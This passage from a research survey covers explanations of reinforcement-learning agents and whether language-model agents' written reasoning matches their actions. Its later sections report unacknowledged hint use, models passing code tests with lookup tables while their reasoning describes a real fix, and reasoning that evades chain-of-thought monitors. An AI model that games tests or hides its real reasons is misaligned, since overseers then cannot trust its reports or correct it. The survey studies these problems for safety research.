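Reward bars made people more accurate in both experiments. Without reward bars, decisive moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding them to reward bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Decisive moments may have helped in close cases. For a driving agent that put speed somewhat ahead of changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with reward bars and decisive moments, and 44% with reward bars and random moments, though this difference could be due to chance. With videos alone, they were right at most 26% of the time.

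The task suited reward bars especially well because the bars showed the rewards that people had to rank. The agents learned with HRA, whose values can be poor forecasts, but the bars still helped people with this task.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people a harder task. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game screen and an explanation, and had to pick which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions with each type of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

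| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts from temporal reward decomposition helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other three goals.

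With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the network relied on different parts of the screen than people expected. SARFA maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, so a type of explanation that helps people find a good move may not help them identify an agent's goal.

Towers had helped develop the two methods that scored best. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, so clearer descriptions might have raised the scores.

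### Finding a blind spot that play doesn't reveal

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not machine learning experts to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The researchers had trained one agent normally and the other without letting it see its own ship. The two agents had similar scores, and watching them play was not enough to reveal the fault. Participants watched a game by each agent and guessed which was faulty, then studied ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. They also said whether the faulty agent could not see aliens, bullets, barriers or its own ship.

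Half of the participants saw counterfactual images generated by Olson and colleagues' networks, and the other half saw real frames from the game. A program chose each real frame by searching 25 million frames for those in which the agent acted differently than in the original, then picking the one whose representation in the agent was most similar to the original's.

After seeing the generated images, 90% of people picked the faulty agent, up from 57%. Nobody had identified the blind spot from the videos, but 60% did with these images. After seeing the real frames, 47% picked the faulty agent, down from 63%, although this drop could be due to chance. Only 17% identified the blind spot, compared with the 12.5% that Olson and colleagues would expect from guessing.

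The real frames accurately showed situations in which the agent acted differently. But they often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. In some, the faulty agent's ship was in a different position, which hid the blind spot. The generated images looked less realistic, averaging 4.0 out of 6 in a separate test, compared with 5.0 for real frames. However, the faulty agent's ship was always in its original position in these images, which gave people a clue that its position didn't affect the agent. The ship also stayed in place in the images for this kind of agent in *GANterfactual-RL*.

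Some details of the experiment may have favoured the generated images. Olson and colleagues adjusted their method to make the changes for the faulty agent easier to see. Before the final guess, participants saw a chart of their earlier answers about what each agent paid attention to, and some said the chart influenced them most. A group that guessed twice without explanations would have shown how much people improve just by thinking again.

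### Ratings and results

All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including those who saw the confusing real frames. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it serves its purpose. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

One proposal is to judge explanations by their "actionability", meaning their ability to change what people do. It recommends measuring this with tasks that have a checkable answer, such as naming an agent's goal or choosing a change that would alter its action. The answer must be checkable because a misleading explanation can also change what people do. The proposal also recommends including a group that sees no explanation. These tests have limits. For example, a goal-naming test can't fairly assess an explanation that states the goal, because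 participants would only have to repeat it.

The ratings in Towers and colleagues' study support this argument. People said they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the sentence naming its next action as from the training video, but they identified the goal correctly about half as often. They rated the reward forecasts lowest for understanding, although their accuracy with the forecasts was second highest. When people felt very confident after reading the next-action sentence, they were right only 21% of the time.

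Septon and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. People were about as satisfied with videos of decisive moments as with reward bars, even though the bars made them more accurate.

People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy for the training videos. They were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings, partly because people's opinions affect whether they adopt a tool. Comparing ratings with results can also show where people's confidence is misplaced.

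Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations with and without human participants. The tests without people found problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations, which fits the earlier criticism that the causal equations of Madumal and colleagues describe the game and not the agent's policy. In the tests with people, participants rated the explanations' usefulness differently depending on whether the aim was to predict the agent's behaviour or to understand it. A usefulness rating therefore means little unless the task is specified, and even then it doesn't show whether people's predictions were right.

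### Does a helpful explanation have to be faithful?

The training videos helped people most in naming an agent's goal, although they show what the agent did in a similar situation rather than how it makes a decision. A goal that takes many moves to achieve may be easier to recognize from behaviour than from the reasons for one move. An explanation can therefore help with this task without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

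None of these experiments directly tests whether faithfulness makes an explanation more helpful. Researchers could test this by showing some people an agent's real reward bars and others similar-looking bars from a different agent. If both groups found the same number of faults, the bars might be helping only by making people look more closely. This is plausible because the after-action review helped people find more faults without giving them more information about the agent.

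To find some faults, however, people need accurate information about what the agent computes. The tank agent predicted penalties it would never receive but still attacked sensibly, so a video of its play would not have revealed the fault.

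## Whether language-model agents act on the reasons they state

An agent built on a language model writes its reasons in ordinary sentences, so people can compare them with its actions without reward bars or saliency maps. A mismatch can arise when the agent forms a belief from what it observes, reasons from that belief to a conclusion, or acts on that conclusion. In poker, for example, it might judge how good its cards are, conclude that it should raise, and then raise. If it announces a raise and then folds, it has failed to act on its conclusion. If its reasoning supports a raise but it announces a call and then calls, its action matches the announcement but not the reasoning.

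### Announcing a move and making it

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked both the models' reasoning and their actions in Texas Hold'em poker. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, with copies of the same model in all four seats. DeepSeek-Reasoner is a reasoning model, a type trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The other two wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt asked for it. Wang did not train any of them on poker.

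Some prompts required the agent to write its decision on a labelled line, then give its move in a format the game could read. The written decision and the move differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

A cruder method gave very different results. A program ignored the labelled line, searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", and took the last one as the agent's conclusion. By this method, Haiku's actions contradicted its conclusions 26.4% of the time, and Flash-Lite's did 22.0% of the time. But if an agent wrote that it should raise now and should call against a bigger bet, and then raised, the program would wrongly count a contradiction because "should call" came last. The program also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses.

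The low rates are convincing, but the test is easy because the agent only has to repeat a word it has just written. The test doesn't show whether an agent would follow a plan it announced many moves earlier. DeepSeek's rate also covers only the 62% of its responses that included the labelled line.

### Stating a rule and overriding it

To test the reasoning itself, Wang gave the agents a betting rule based on two numbers. Equity is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call:

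pot odds = call ÷ (pot + call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Ignoring later bets, calling is profitable on average if the agent wins more than one time in six. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. The agent had to write its equity, its pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines.

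In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, far below its equity. Haiku copied the rule correctly but announced a call. It said a call was profitable, but the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify a raise.

Wang found 218 such lapses in 1,928 readable decisions, or 11.3%. In 99.5% of the lapses, Haiku chose a more cautious move than the rule required. Few were borderline, since Haiku's stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

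Wang argues that if Haiku simply couldn't compare the numbers, it would make mistakes in both directions. This argument depends on how often the rule required each move, because any departure from "raise" is cautious by definition. An experiment gives better evidence that hedging contributed to the lapses. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, lapses fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Of the remaining lapses, 96.4% were still cautious.

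DeepSeek made different mistakes. Wang compared each move with a reference move, calculated by applying a similar rule to an equity estimate from 500 simulated deals. The table shows why the agents' moves differed from it:

| Cause of the error | Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline hand | 28.8% | 40.1% |

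DeepSeek broke the stated rule in only 3.1% of its readable decisions. But when its equity estimates were far off, they were too low about four times out of five. An agent that underrates its cards can follow the rule exactly and still play too cautiously, so DeepSeek's caution may come from its estimates. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning made DeepSeek follow the rule more closely, because the two models differ in many other ways.

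It is also unclear whether Haiku's lapses were unfaithful. The rule came from Wang's prompt, and a fixed threshold is a crude guide to poker. Haiku's remark about marginal strength may have been its real reason for calling. If so, the rule it had copied didn't drive the decision. However, in the log Wang prints, the remark comes after the decision, so Haiku may have added it as a justification. Giving Haiku the same cards against a single opponent would help test this.

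Putting a betting rule in the prompt did not reliably make agents follow it. When Haiku was given a rule but did not have to write out the steps, it made the reference move 54.6% of the time. When it was given no rule but was told to think step by step, it made that move 61.0% of the time.

### Calculating the best choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a much larger gap in a simpler game. The agent has 50 turns to press buttons that give random rewards, and some buttons give higher rewards on average than others. To play well, it has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have given the best rewards so far.

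A standard rule called UCB balances these aims by scoring each button. The score is the button's average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses that button more often. The agent presses any untried buttons first, then chooses the button with the highest score. For example, a button with an average reward of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2 scores lower than one with an average of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.6.

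The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a language model they had not trained on the game, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was correct, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. According to the paper's results, the model made this greedy choice in 58% of these cases and the correct choice in 21%, but the figure for the greedy choice in the paper's introduction is 64%.

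This test compares the model's calculation directly with its action, so it doesn't show whether the model drew the wrong conclusion or drew the right one but didn't act on it. Wang's results make the first explanation more likely, though they come from different models and a different game.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote a chain of thought before each choice, and the game's rewards reinforced both the text and the choice. After training, both models earned rewards closer to an ideal player's. With ten buttons, the 2B model had tried only 40% of them before training. Training raised this share by 12%, after an initial fall. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new button had a larger effect, raising the share from 50% to 70%.

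The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the 27B model, which they did not train. Their evidence for the smaller models is mainly that they explored better and earned higher rewards, but an agent could try more buttons without following its own calculations any more closely.

Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to choose whichever button appeared most often in its record of past turns, even if that button gave low rewards. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, training cut these choices from 70% to 35%. With many more repetitions, the tendency remained strong.

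Writing out a chain of thought helped the agent play. When the 2B model was trained without one, it barely matched the untrained model that wrote one. This shows that the reasoning was useful, but not that each choice followed from it.

### Beliefs that agents have but don't use

An agent may also go wrong before it writes anything, by misreading the evidence or failing to act on what it has inferred. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested how models turn observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss without training them on the games.

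In one game, the agent and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the agent has to estimate from earlier rounds. The agent can then calculate which choice has the higher expected reward. Suppose A gives the agent a reward of 6 if the opponent also chooses A and nothing otherwise, while B always gives 4. If the agent estimates that the opponent will choose A 80% of the time, the expected reward from A is 4.8, so the agent should choose A.

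The researchers trained probes to read the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity, and asked the models to state it. Across several games, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons. A model's stated belief can therefore leave out information that the model has already extracted from the game.

The models also made poor use of the information. In about 95% of the A-or-B games, choosing the best reply to the belief found by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. The models would also have done better by acting on their stated beliefs. One reason was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

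To test whether the models used the information the probes had found, Sobotka and colleagues edited the models' internal activity, as in the Sokoban experiments, to represent a different belief about the opponent. In the A-or-B game, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against an opponent who fit the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the choices more, but did not consistently raise the models' earnings.

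These results are weak evidence about chains of thought, because the models had to answer the A-or-B game with a single letter. They might have used their beliefs better if they had been able to write out the arithmetic. The gap also depends on the model and the game. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### How beliefs change while an agent reasons

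In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The agent is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

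The researchers stopped the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model what type of opponent it faced and what it would do. The table compares its answers before and after the full chain of thought, over 50 games against each opponent:

| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
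| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the agent defects, then always defects | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Copies the agent's last move | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The model's belief about its opponent settled 29% to 88% of the way through the text, depending on the opponent, while its choice typically settled at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in choice better than the reverse. This is consistent with the reasoning leading to the decision, unlike the cases in which Cox and colleagues could predict a model's answer before it began to write.

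But the model did not always need a belief about its opponent to choose well. Against the random opponent, it usually made the best move without knowing whom it was facing, because it tended to defect when uncertain and defecting is the best move against that opponent. An observer who saw only the move might wrongly credit it to a correct reading of the opponent.

Reasoning made the choice worse against the opponent that copies the agent's last move. The prompt gives a 70% chance that the game will continue after each round, so continued cooperation is worth 3 ÷ 0.3, or 10 points on average. Defecting from then on earns 5 points at once and 1 in each later round, or about 7.3 on average. The model still defected increasingly often. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the same text.

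Some of these errors were understandable because the model saw only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, an opponent that copies looks the same as one that always defects. The model's choice to defect then follows from its stated belief, even though the belief is wrong.

The researchers also used a method that reads likely words from a model's internal activity. In 70.6% of rounds, they found words about punishment or retaliation that never appeared in the chain of thought. A word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates, a standard that is easy to meet over a long text. The researchers did not test whether removing these ideas from the network changed its choice, so the ideas may not have influenced the choice.

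### Admitting to a hint

Researchers can test more directly for missing reasons by adding an influence themselves, as Cheah and colleagues did. In the best-known version, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. This tests whether the model mentions in its written reasoning something that affected its conclusion, rather than whether it acts on that conclusion.

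*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential version of the test, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They used two models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

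These rates are low, but models without such training may have even lower ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models were much more reliable at describing the cues that had influenced them than any of the ordinary models tested. They also found evidence that training with a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers, makes responses less faithful. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on what is rewarded.

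Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights, all trained partly with reinforcement learning. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

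How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to a tendency to agree with someone, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reports one kind of influence may therefore omit another.

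The exact rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between the models with the highest and lowest rates is much larger, at 50 points.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers leave out much of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

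### Exploiting the reward without mentioning it

Agents can encounter shortcuts in their work that resemble the artificial hints added to multiple-choice questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a training task in which a model has to repair a faulty program and earns its reward by passing a set of visible tests. The model can cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected answers, while its chain of thought may describe a genuine search for the fault. The researchers count how many solutions are lookup tables and how often the table also appears in the reasoning.

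A model's written reasoning may be more likely to reveal an exploit that takes more thought. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), people who monitor the reasoning can catch exploits that a model has to work out in writing, but models often don't mention simpler ones. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning, so the low rates at which models acknowledge using hints in tests may not apply to elaborate exploits.

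*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that badly chosen rewards can also make a model's reasoning less useful, and describes a partial remedy. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The paper lists other threats to it, including penalizing a model during training when a monitor objects to its reasoning, and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade.

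### Whether written reasoning will remain useful

A chain of thought can help people catch misbehaviour even if it omits some influences on a model's decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the reasoning do better than those that see only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

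Newer evidence suggests that this advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and their ability to control what their reasoning contains. Either ability could make written reasoning less informative. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning when the base model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

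draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes along with doing more work without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) likewise reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

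OpenAI acknowledges that its two measures are imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down the reasoning it uses, and a model that can disguise its reasoning might not disguise it. Both abilities make unfaithful reasoning easier, but measuring them doesn't show how often it occurs.

Training may also be able to restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The stage was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy one. But as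 with the driving models, a chain of thought can fit an output without having caused it.
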